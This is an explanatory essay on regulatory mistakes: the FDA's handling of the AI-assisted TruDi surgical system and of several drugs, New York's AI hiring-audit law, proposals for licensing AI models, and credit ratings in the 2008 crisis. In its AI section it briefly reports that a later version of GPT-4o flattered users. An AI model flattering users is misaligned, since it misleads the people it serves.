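The reports are also poor evidence of cause. The FDA cautions that they often lack detail, that several may describe the same incident, and that they are not enough on their own to place blame. Medtronic reviewed 16 reports that its AI heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses, and concluded that the device had missed only one. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. At least 115 of them mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming.

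Two patients who had strokes after sinus operations, in June 2022 and May 2023, are suing in Texas, claiming that TruDi's AI contributed to their injuries. One also alleges that Acclarent "lowered its safety standards" to rush out the new technology and aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of it. Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says the FDA reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that "there is no credible evidence" of a causal connection. Reuters could not verify the patients' claims. The same surgeon performed both operations, which makes any effect of the software harder to isolate.

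A recall gives firmer evidence that a change to TruDi went wrong. On 21 September 2023 Acclarent told customers to stop using certain curettes, which are scraping tools, with version 2.3.1 of the software until they had installed a newer version. The screen could show the tip of the curette in the wrong place. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) lists possible consequences including a leak of cerebrospinal fluid, impaired vision and damage to the base of the skull. The agency gave the cause as "Software Design Change". But its record contains nothing about AI, and the lawsuits concern operations to widen the sinuses with a balloon, so the recall doesn't establish whether their claims are true.

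Acclarent had sold the faulty software under the clearance for version 2 of TruDi. Two months before the recall, the FDA cleared version 3. In a copy of the clearance published by Innolitics, the application is dated 23 June 2023 and the FDA's letter 21 July, four weeks later. The FDA assessed version 3 by comparing it with version 2 (the predicate), and version 2's software soon needed correcting.

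To support the application, the company compared the positions TruDi displayed with those from a highly accurate robot. It also rehearsed a whole procedure. The error was 1.2 millimetres, compared with 1.1 for version 2 and a specification of 2. The summary states that clinical data were not necessary. It lists a three-dimensional view of the path to the target as one of the enhancements but does not mention machine learning.

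The FDA seems to have followed procedure in its decision on version 3, but that decision came after both strokes, so it can't have allowed the software into those operations. Neither the clearance nor the recall record shows whether the FDA reviewed the AI features that Acclarent announced in 2021. If the company reasonably judged that it did not need a new application, it followed the rules, and any resulting harm would point to a gap in them. If it knowingly lowered its standards, as one lawsuit alleges, the problem is closer to misconduct.

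The FDA also needs skilled staff to check whether AI devices remain safe as they change. Reuters reports that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one FDA unit left in early 2025, some of them laid off, and that the workload of some reviewers has since nearly doubled. The health department says the agency holds AI devices to the same rigorous standards as any other product. The departures came too late to explain TruDi's clearance in 2023, but they leave the FDA with fewer specialists for more devices. Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation at Washington University, told Reuters that the FDA's traditional approach "is not up to the task" and that makers of AI devices often cite predicates that contained no AI.

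### A hiring audit that covered too little

New York City relies on outside auditors rather than government approval to check automated hiring and promotion tools. Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, bars employers from using such a tool unless it has had an independent bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and give candidates or employees certain notices.

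*Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) explains that the required audit compares how a tool treats people of different sexes and of different races or ethnicities. A tool that rejected everyone over 50 could therefore show no disparity in the audit. The law also doesn't require a good result, so an employer that publishes terrible figures has met the audit requirement, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

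Even for sex and race, the measure can miss a serious bias. When a tool accepts or rejects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate for the most-selected group. A result of 1 counts as equal treatment. When a tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the overall median in place of the selection rate.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio of the two groups' rates is 50% divided by 50%, or 1, which looks fair. But the 20 highest scorers might all be men, and if the employer interviews only those 20, no woman gets an interview. The auditor would have calculated the ratio correctly but missed the gap at the top of the ranking, where the employer chose whom to interview.

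Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) made this kind of criticism in *Local Law 144* before the law took effect. They used theoretical examples to show that both the median measure and an earlier proposal to compare average scores can underestimate bias, because neither captures differences across the whole range of scores. The paper does not show how often the measures have missed bias in real tools.

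The city's rules also leave open whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). If recruiters overrule the tool mostly when it recommends women, an audit of the tool alone won't reveal that pattern. Auditors also have to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, so two of them could follow the rules and reach different conclusions about the same employer.

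Some tools may never be audited. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) quotes the law's definition, which covers software used "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". An employer that believes its recruiters make the real decisions may conclude that it doesn't need an audit.

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites research by Groves and colleagues which found that employers published only nineteen audits linked to the law in its first six months. That is a tiny number for a city of New York's size. Employers may have stopped using such tools, decided that the law did not cover theirs, or ignored it. In September 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology judged in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that the law appeared to have been "scoped too narrowly to meaningfully change employer behavior".

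Weak enforcement is a separate problem. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide. The Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), said city officials had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI. Fines start at $500, which may not worry a large employer much.

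More inspections and larger fines could deter employers from breaking the law, but they would not address a biased tool whose owner had obtained and published the required audit. None of these works identifies such a tool, so the New York case is better evidence of how an audit could miss harm than of harm that followed an audit.

Auditors can choose to do more by following the framework for assurance audits. It adds a review of how the organisation governs its tool and an assessment of wider risks, on the grounds that mathematical measures alone are too weak to prevent discrimination. But the law does not require employers to pay for this fuller audit.

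## What do drug approvals show about both kinds of error?

The FDA has judged drugs for far longer than AI devices and generally demands much more evidence for a new drug, but it has still made both kinds of error. It approved Vioxx, a painkiller that caused heart attacks, and Makena, an injection for pregnant women that turned out not to work. Critics also argue that its caution has killed people by keeping good medicines from them.

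Modern drug approval began after a company sold a poison that had passed its own checks. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company tested a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common drug for strep throat, for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating AI, reports that the company shipped 633 crates and that more than 100 people died because the liquid contained a chemical used as antifreeze. In 1938 Congress made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but gave the FDA only 60 days to object. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the limit to 180 days and also required trials of effectiveness.

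### How a drug gets approved

A company usually tests a new drug on people in three phases. In phase 1, it gives the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find a tolerable dose. In phase 2, it tries the drug on perhaps a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. In phase 3, hundreds or thousands of patients take either the drug or a comparison, such as a placebo. The FDA has traditionally wanted at least two adequate and well-controlled trials, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*, but companies increasingly use faster approval routes that often require fewer and shorter trials.

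FDA physicians, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists then review the company's data. They consider whether the benefits outweigh the risks for the proposed use, whether the label is appropriate and whether the company can make the drug to a consistent quality. The agency can ask an outside advisory committee for advice but doesn't have to follow it. Once the drug is on sale, doctors, patients and companies report suspected side effects. The FDA can order more studies, strengthen the warnings on the label (a boxed warning is the most serious kind) or try to withdraw its approval.

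A cancer drug that kills some patients can deserve approval if it saves many more, so approving a drug is not a claim that it is harmless.

### Vioxx

The FDA approved rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, in May 1999 for arthritis and acute pain. Older painkillers such as naproxen can damage the stomach, and Merck hoped Vioxx would do so less often. Merck's VIGOR trial, which *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* describes, gave 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis either Vioxx or naproxen. Patients on Vioxx had roughly half as many serious stomach and bowel injuries as those on naproxen, but more heart attacks.

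The FDA received these results in June 2000. The heart attack rates were 0.5% with Vioxx and 0.1% with naproxen, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* If the groups were equal in size, that would mean about 20 heart attacks against four. Because VIGOR had no placebo group, it could not show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. The trial's investigators suggested that naproxen protected the heart, as aspirin does. But to explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent four heart attacks in five, far more than aspirin prevents.

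In February 2001 the FDA prepared two reports on possible heart problems linked to Vioxx. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* recounts that outside scientists urged the agency to request further safety trials, but the FDA only required Merck to add precautions to the label. From April 2002 the label warned of heart attacks and strokes, and the drug stayed on sale for almost two and a half more years. In September 2004 APPROVe, a trial of whether Vioxx could prevent bowel polyps, found that after 18 months of treatment, patients taking the drug had more heart attacks and strokes than those taking a placebo. Merck withdrew Vioxx that month.

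Estimates of the harm vary widely. More than 80 million people took Vioxx, and APPROVe found 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* combines these figures to suggest a possible 1.3 million extra cases worldwide. That is probably much too high, because it assumes that everyone who took Vioxx had the same added risk as trial patients who took it daily for a long time. Graham and colleagues (2005) estimated roughly 100,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* reports their estimate as up to 120,000 cardiovascular events, of which 40,000 to 60,000 were fatal.

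The original approval may have been reasonable, since shorter trials can easily miss a danger that becomes clear after 18 months. What happened after VIGOR is harder to defend. By then the FDA had evidence of a specific and deadly risk from a large randomised trial. There were two explanations for the result, and a placebo trial could have shown which was right. Nobody required Merck to run one, and the answer came instead from a trial on polyps.

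Routine reports of side effects were unlikely to settle the matter either. *Early Identification* estimates that doctors and patients fail to report more than 90% of serious drug reactions. Their reports are especially poor at revealing extra cases of a common illness, because a doctor whose 70-year-old patient has a heart attack, for example, has little reason to suspect an arthritis pill.

Merck's conduct also makes Vioxx only partly a case of an error made within the rules. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, documents from lawsuits showed that the company had manipulated data to play down safety results, and the published report of another Merck trial left out some of the deaths.

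### Why a new warning doesn't prove a mistake

Many drugs turn out to have risks that the FDA did not know about when it approved them. Downing and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs and biological medicines that the agency approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. HealthDay (2017) reports that 32% of them had at least one safety event after approval. There were 123 events in all: 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and three withdrawals.

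Most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist's account of the study. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 5,000. If 1,000 people take it in a trial, there is an 82% chance that none of them will have liver failure, but if a million people later take it, about 200 will. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one case, the company would need to give the drug to about 15,000 people, and a single case might not show that the drug was responsible. The FDA could demand trials that large for every drug, but patients would wait longer and companies would abandon some drugs that work.

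If the FDA learns of such a risk and adds a warning, its decision to approve the drug may still have been right. The drug's benefits may still outweigh its risks, especially once doctors know which patients should avoid it. Cancer drugs give some evidence of this. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* found that, of 52 drugs approved between 2011 and 2020 through this faster route, 36 later had some safety action. These included 26 of the 33 drugs (79%) that went on to earn full approval and 6 of the 11 (55%) that left the market. Counting warnings as errors would therefore make the FDA's record look worse for the drugs that succeeded, though the difference could be chance, and drugs that stay on sale have more time to collect warnings.

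### Makena's indirect evidence

Approving a drug that doesn't work is also a mistake, even if no safety problem appears. The FDA knowingly takes this risk when it grants accelerated approval, which it has used since 1992 for serious diseases, especially those without a good treatment. The company can show that the drug changes a surrogate endpoint, an indirect measure such as tumour size, instead of showing that patients feel better, function better or live longer. The change must be "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, but neither the law nor the FDA defines how likely that is, as the HHS Office of Inspector General's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025) points out. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, often while patients are already using the drug.

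Makena was a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. In the trial behind its approval, 36.3% of women who received the hormone gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 54.9% of those given a placebo. The researchers stopped the trial early because the benefit seemed clear, according to *Safety review of hydroxyprogesterone caproate*. Stopping early can exaggerate an effect, because researchers tend to stop when the results happen to look best.

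FDA reviewers of Makena questioned whether a reduction in early births was a good enough surrogate, told the company they would not approve its first application, and recommended more trials. The statistical reviewer was unconvinced without a second trial, but agreed after three rounds of review to leave most of the remaining concerns to a confirmatory study. The FDA approved the drug in 2011.

That study, PROLONG, was larger and ended in 2019. *Progesterone Exposure in Pregnancy, Obstetric Stabilization, and Developmental Outcomes* reports that PROLONG found no reduction in births before 35 weeks or in illness among the babies. *17-Alpha-Hydroxyprogesterone vs. Placebo for Preventing of Recurrent Preterm Birth*, which pooled the randomised trials, also found no benefit.

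Getting the drug off the market took almost four more years. An advisory committee voted only 9 to 7 for withdrawal, and the manufacturer refused to withdraw Makena voluntarily because women had no approved alternative. In October 2020, the FDA announced that it intended to end the approval. The manufacturer requested a hearing, which took place two years later, and a second committee then voted 14 to 1 against the drug. In April 2023, the FDA withdrew approval of Makena and its generic copies. Companies had always agreed to withdraw drugs approved on promising early data, and Makena was the first such drug that the agency formally forced off the market, according to Fortune (2023).

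When the FDA approved Makena in 2011, it had determined only that a benefit was reasonably likely, not that the drug worked. A prediction of that kind can be correct even when the benefit never appears, so the approval was not necessarily a mistake. The FDA accepts that it will approve some drugs that don't work so that good ones reach patients sooner. The years between the failed trial and the withdrawal are much harder to excuse, because women were still paying for injections that could cause blood clots and depression.

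### Aduhelm's disputed process

Makena's reviewers eventually agreed to approve it. With Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, the dispute was about how the FDA reached its decision.

Biogen ran two identically designed trials to test whether the drug slowed cognitive decline, but stopped both when an interim analysis suggested it might not. The final data showed a benefit in one trial and none in the other. FDA staff worked with Biogen to find out why. In November 2020 the agency asked an advisory committee whether the positive trial could count as primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the 11 members said no and the other was uncertain.

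In June 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm on different grounds, granting it accelerated approval because it reduced amyloid plaques, which are protein deposits in the brain. The FDA had never asked the committee whether plaque reduction was an adequate surrogate for clinical benefit, and the agency's own statistical reviewer objected that Biogen had designed the trials to test something else. Three committee members resigned, some complaining that the process "made a mockery" of the committee's role, according to *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease*.

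The FDA also kept poor records of its meetings with Biogen. The Inspector General found five documented meetings between July 2019 and July 2020, whereas congressional staff counted at least 40. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), which reports the staff's 18-month investigation for the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees, found that the FDA had used atypical procedures and deviated from its own guidance. In the FDA's defence, the law gives it wide discretion, and senior officials wrote down their reasons for overruling the statistician, including how badly patients needed a treatment. Some reviewers thought the evidence justified full approval.

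In 2024 Biogen stopped selling Aduhelm and ended the confirmatory trial, so it may never be clear whether the drug worked. But the FDA's decision to treat plaque reduction as a sign of likely benefit looks better than it did in 2021, because in 2023 a confirmatory trial verified that lecanemab, another drug that reduces plaques, benefits patients. The FDA could therefore have reached a defensible answer on Aduhelm through a bad process, whereas its careful process for Makena led it to approve a drug that didn't work.

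One questionable approval can also make the next one easier. In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen, a drug for a fatal muscle disease, although its review team thought the effect on the surrogate measure was too small. It later approved three similar drugs based on the same measure. The clinical reviewer for one of them doubted that the evidence met the standard but felt bound by the earlier approvals. Something similar happens with medical devices when regulators clear each new product by comparing it with an older one.

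Since December 2022, the FDA has been able to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and it can withdraw failed drugs faster. The HHS Office of Inspector General also recommended that the agency specify when an internal council should advise on difficult applications. The FDA disagreed, and the Inspector General's office closed that recommendation as unimplemented in May 2026. The FDA followed a second recommendation, to document its meetings with companies properly.

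Follow-up studies can run late under ordinary approvals as well. In 2021 the FDA approved Tavneos, for a group of rare autoimmune diseases, although its own experts had argued against approval, partly because of limited safety data. The agency ordered a 300-patient safety study. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports that the company had enrolled 21 patients by autumn 2025, when the drug had been on sale for about four years. The study was meant to look for liver damage, among other things, and the FDA has since identified dozens of cases with a possible or probable link to Tavneos.

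### The cost of waiting

The patients a drug injures can sometimes be identified, but those who would have lived if the FDA had approved a drug two years earlier almost never can. The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure this loss in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), a study of the 1962 law that required companies to prove new drugs were effective. Companies introduced roughly 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman used the earlier years to predict how many drugs would have appeared without the law, and attributed most of the fall to it.

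Having fewer new drugs would have helped consumers if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors stop prescribing drugs that don't work, so if the law had kept out many bad ones, sales of newer drugs should have held up better than sales of older ones. He found little sign of this, and experts' ratings did not suggest a large improvement in quality either. After weighing the savings on useless drugs against the loss of useful ones, he concluded that the law cost consumers as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

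The physician William Wardell compared the United States with Britain and found that many new drugs reached British patients first, or reached only them, a pattern that became known as the "drug lag". He later estimated that practolol, a heart drug available in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal linings, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Other drugs of the same type proved safer and saved lives after heart attacks, so waiting for this kind of drug hurt some Americans even though it spared others practolol's side effects.

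Peltzman's critics pointed out that the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962 and had fallen in other countries too. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) found that drug research had also become less productive in Britain, but the decline was steeper in the United States. This suggests that the law caused part of the fall, though probably less than Peltzman thought.

His use of sales to judge quality is also doubtful. The FDA reviewed more than 3,400 products that had entered the market between 1938 and 1962 and eventually found about 1,000 of them ineffective. Doctors had prescribed some of these for years. A count of new drugs also gives a minor variation on an old pill the same weight as a cure. The drug lag was probably real and sometimes deadly, but this evidence can't show how many people the lag killed.

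### Approvals just before a deadline

In 1992 Congress responded to complaints about delay by letting the FDA collect fees from drug companies to hire more staff. In return, the agency accepted review deadlines, now generally ten months for a standard drug and six for a priority one. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

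Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn asked in 2008 whether the deadlines had made the FDA careless. They reported that 14% of drugs approved shortly before a deadline later received a boxed warning or left the market over safety, compared with 3% of other drugs. FDA officials found errors in the data. Carpenter conceded that his team had missed four or five boxed warnings but said that the FDA's own records omitted others. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15% of 88 drugs and 5% of 226. These are only about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few could change the result considerably.

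*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, a longer follow-up by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011), showed that the deadlines changed the timing of FDA decisions. A priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month, as the deadline approached, as in the fourth. Approvals did not cluster this way before the deadlines existed. Among drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new boxed warning and 6.9 times the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons.

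The rush may have harmed the final stage of the review, when officials settle the label and plan how to manage known risks. But difficult drugs may take longer to review. If so, more of the drugs that reach the deadline would be difficult ones, and more would later cause trouble, even if nobody hurried. Carpenter and colleagues allowed for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, said that their analysis left out obvious alternative explanations and still had errors in its data. Using a cleaned data set, they found no robust or statistically significant effect.

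Nardinelli's criticism could be right even though he was an economist at the FDA, which had an interest in the answer. In 2017 Downing and colleagues also found that drugs approved close to a deadline had safety events at nearly twice the rate of other drugs. The pattern is therefore probably real, but it is unclear how much of it the deadlines caused. Carpenter and colleagues accept that faster access to good drugs could outweigh the harm, even if the deadlines caused all of it.

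### An FDA for AI?

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that companies should release AI models once they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", Tech Jack Solutions reported. The 2024 paper *Certified Safe* had already examined this idea and proposed that a company should need a regulator's permission to train any model above a certain size. The regulator and the company would then agree on a list of requirements and a test for each. If the trained model passed, the regulator would permit its release and set conditions for its use.

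*Certified Safe* acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to write a complete list of requirements or design a reliable test for each. A company could also use an unapproved model internally without ever releasing it. Carpenter (of the deadline study) and Carson Ezell were more sceptical in *An FDA for AI?*, published the same year. They argued that even defining the product a regulator would approve is hard, and that experts cannot reliably estimate how likely many of the harms are.

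A White House order in June 2026 set up voluntary evaluations instead and specified that they are not a licensing regime, according to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that OpenAI proposed its own federal framework the next day and that a bipartisan draft bill appeared around the same time. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the voluntary system has become licensing in practice, with the president deciding which standards models must meet and when companies may release them. Both think tanks worry that a president could use such power to punish companies he dislikes.

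Other critics warn that caution can do harm. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, predicts that mandatory vetting would do little for security and considerably harm innovation and competition. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* warns that nervous officials could block AI services that could save patients' lives. The drug lag makes this worry reasonable, but it can't show how large the loss would be for AI.

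Makena's history applies to AI more directly. Testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is rather like measuring a surrogate endpoint. The FDA could check its surrogate by following women and their babies, but nobody can run a confirmatory trial of a catastrophe, so an AI regulator might never learn that its surrogate was poor. For more common harms, such as bad medical advice, the regulator could order a follow-up study, but the Tavneos case suggests it should make the company start the study before release and set a penalty for falling behind schedule.

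AI developers also rush to meet launch dates, which may affect safety tests the way deadlines seem to affect drug reviews. If companies published when they finished each test and when they had planned to launch, researchers could look for the same pattern.

The comparison is weaker in other ways. A pill bought today contains the same molecule as the pill in the trial, whereas OpenAI kept changing GPT-4o after its release. A ten-month review of each update would have been far too slow, and a review of only the original model would have missed the later version that flattered users. A drug's harms also fall mostly on the people who take it and usually build up over months or years, which gives a regulator time to notice. A model that helps someone release a pathogen could kill people who never used it, before anyone could add a warning.

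Mistaken refusals might also be harder to detect. Wardell could estimate what American patients were missing by looking at Britain, where doctors were already using the drugs. Researchers could make the same comparison if one country blocked an AI model that others allowed, but not if a developer shelved a safe model everywhere, because no country would be using it.

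## Why did top credit ratings fail in 2007 and 2008?

A company that sells bonds can choose among several private rating agencies and pays the one it picks, whereas an American drug company must get its drug approved by the FDA. In the years before 2007, the rating agencies gave their highest rating to tens of thousands of complex securities, many of them built from American mortgages. Many of the securities turned out to be much riskier than the rating implied, and their collapse helped cause a worldwide financial crisis.

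A bond is a loan that investors can buy and sell, and a credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely the borrower is to repay it. The best rating is AAA, followed by AA, A and BBB. Anything below the BBB range is "speculative", or junk. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominate the ratings business. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) cites Fitch's estimates that about one in 500 AAA corporate bonds defaults within ten years, compared with one in 14 at the bottom of the BBB range.

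### How risky loans became triple-A securities

About 60% of structured products were rated triple-A, compared with fewer than 1% of corporate bond issues. To make a structured product, a bank pools a large number of loans, such as mortgages, and sells investors claims on the payments. It divides the claims into layers, called tranches. If some borrowers stop paying, the owners of the junior layer lose money first, and the owners of the senior layer lose nothing until the losses have wiped out every layer below theirs.

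Suppose a bank pools two loans, each with a 10% chance of default. Each loan pays $1, or nothing if it defaults. The junior layer pays $1 only if both borrowers repay, while the senior layer pays $1 unless both default. If the defaults are independent, the chance that both loans default is 10% of 10%, or 1%, so the senior layer is a fairly safe security made from two risky loans.

But borrowers often get into trouble together, for example when a factory closes or house prices fall. If *p* is each loan's chance of default and *ρ* is the correlation between the defaults, the chance that both default is

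*p*² + *ρ* × *p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 10%, this comes to 1% plus 9% times the correlation:

| Correlation between defaults | Senior layer fails | Junior layer fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

The two chances always add up to 20%, because correlation doesn't change the loans' average total loss and only moves risk from the junior layer to the senior one. An analyst who judged each loan perfectly but wrongly assumed the loans were independent could therefore judge the senior layer to be more than five times safer than it was. The agencies had little experience with this problem because they had built their expertise on single companies' bonds, which they could rate one at a time.

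Banks also repackaged the layers that few investors wanted. In the example, a junior layer has a 19% chance of failing if defaults are independent. A bank can pool it with the junior layer from another pair of loans and divide the result again. The new senior layer fails only if both junior layers fail. The chance of that is 3.6% if the two pairs are unrelated, but 19% if the junior layers always fail together. Securities made by pooling and layering debts are called collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs, and one made from the layers of other CDOs is a CDO-squared.

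### How small errors grew

Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds each to see how much a wrong assumption could matter. They gave each bond a 5% chance of default within five years, assumed that investors would recover half the value of a defaulted bond, and set the correlation at 0.2 within each pool and zero between pools. The junior layer of each pool took the first 6% of losses, the middle layer the next 6%, and the senior layer the rest. The senior layers earned a triple-A rating, and the middle layers only just counted as investment grade. The researchers then pooled the 40 middle layers and divided the new pool into layers the same way. The middle layer of the new pool was also rated triple-A.

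Then they changed one assumption at a time and rated everything again:

| Assumption | Senior layer of an original pool | Middle layer of the second security |
|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | AAA | AAA |
| 7.5% chance of default | AAA | BBB range |
| 10% chance of default | A range | Too low to rate |
| Correlation of 0.4 | A range | B range |
| Correlation of 0.6 | BBB range | C |

When the chance of default doubled to 10%, the original senior layer lost about 0.01% of its expected payoff, while the middle layer of the second security lost half. Both had started with the same rating, so an investor who looked only at ratings couldn't have told them apart.

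The assumptions behind the real ratings were also harder to get right than those in the simulation. Lending to subprime borrowers, who had weak credit histories, grew from $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, so there was little evidence of how these loans would perform in a housing slump. The CDOs were also not very diverse. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2010) reports that about 70% of the securities in CDOs backed by such assets were residential mortgage or home equity securities, and that about 75% of the mortgages dated from 2005 and 2006. The models assumed that good loans in one region would make up for bad ones in another. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, found that borrowers instead defaulted in large numbers across the country.

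### Downgrades and losses

Moody's gave its top rating, triple-A, to 9,029 mortgage-backed securities in 2006, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Moody's Faulted for Chasing Market Share* (2010). The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A that year. Across all structured finance, Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of which had been triple-A. On one day in January 2008, S&P downgraded, or warned that it might downgrade, more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs, according to a Senate subcommittee's report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*.

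A downgrade doesn't mean that investors have lost money. Heitfield (2017) shows that triple-A mortgage securities issued in 2007 were trading at half their face value by the middle of 2008. But many went on to pay most of what they owed. NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis* summarises work by Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig, who followed mortgage securities without government backing until the end of 2013. Total losses were about 6.5% of the securities' pre-crisis value. Triple-A securities lost 2.3% on average, and subprime triple-A securities did well compared with other parts of the market.

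That is still a poor result for a rating that is supposed to mean almost no risk, and it might have been worse without the government's rescues. But it suggests that the first round of layering mostly protected senior investors, as it did in the simulation. CDOs made from those securities did much worse. Of the 30 triple-A tranches of such CDOs that Merrill Lynch underwrote in 2007, 27 fell to junk, and *Credit Rating Crisis* attributes 42% of financial institutions' write-downs worldwide to this kind of CDO. Ospina and Uhlig's findings are therefore good evidence against the claim that triple-A mortgage securities were worthless, but they don't justify the CDO ratings.

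### A rating as a licence

Investors could have examined the loans themselves, but financial rules gave them strong reasons to rely on the ratings. American money market funds, which many people use like savings accounts, had to hold 97% of their securities in the top short-term rating category. International rules let banks hold half as much capital against triple-A securities as against other investment-grade ones. This left banks more money to lend or invest, so even a banker who doubted a security could gain from its triple-A rating.

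If the law requires a rating, issuers will keep buying ratings even when nobody learns anything from them, because a rating gives them access to a market. The law professor Frank Partnoy calls this a "regulatory licence". In *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* (2017), he contrasts it with the older view that rating agencies depend on their reputations, much as restaurant critics do, and will lose customers if they are often wrong. American regulators had written ratings into some of their rules since the 1930s, but began to rely on them more heavily in the mid-1970s. As such rules multiplied, the agencies became more profitable.

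Partnoy goes further and argues that ratings have "little or no informational value". That seems too strong for ordinary corporate bonds, since Fitch's estimated default rates rise at every step from AAA down to C. He replies that anyone who followed market prices and read the news could produce ratings that track defaults about as well. Either way, a rating can be worth buying for its legal effect even if it is wrong, so the agency loses less business from its mistakes than it otherwise would.

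### How honest was the mistake?

The agencies have a reasonable defence. They stress that ratings are meant only to rank securities by long-run risk, not to give exact chances of default. Almost everyone else also treated structured products like ordinary bonds, including investors and the regulators who wrote the capital rules. In 2005 a committee of central bankers concluded that the agencies' conflicts of interest were probably no worse for structured products than for other bonds. Because one housing crash hit all these securities at once, the thousands of downgrades are closer to one failed forecast than to thousands of separate mistakes.

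The forecast still looks careless. In March 2007, Fitch told staff at First Pacific Advisors, an investment firm, that its model assumed house prices would keep rising by a few per cent a year, as they had for 50 years, according to the firm's chief executive, Robert Rodriguez. Fitch said that if prices instead fell by 1% or 2% a year for a long time, the model would "break down completely", and the damage might reach AA or triple-A layers. Fitch evidently knew how much its ratings depended on rising prices, and a modest fall was conceivable. Moody's made a simpler mistake. In May 2008 it admitted that a software bug had caused it to give triple-A ratings to billions of dollars of securities.

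An analyst could have followed these models honestly and still got the wrong answer, but the agencies did not always follow them. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs and found that a leading agency had often allowed a larger triple-A layer than its main model supported. The less triple-A debt the model allowed, the more the agency tended to add. The researchers could not easily explain these adjustments by factors that might have justified them, and the CDOs with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely.

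In this case, judgement seems to have made a bad model's results worse. That complicates the Commission's criticism that financial firms and rating agencies let mathematical models replace judgement, because judgement is an improvement only if the person using it wants the right answer.

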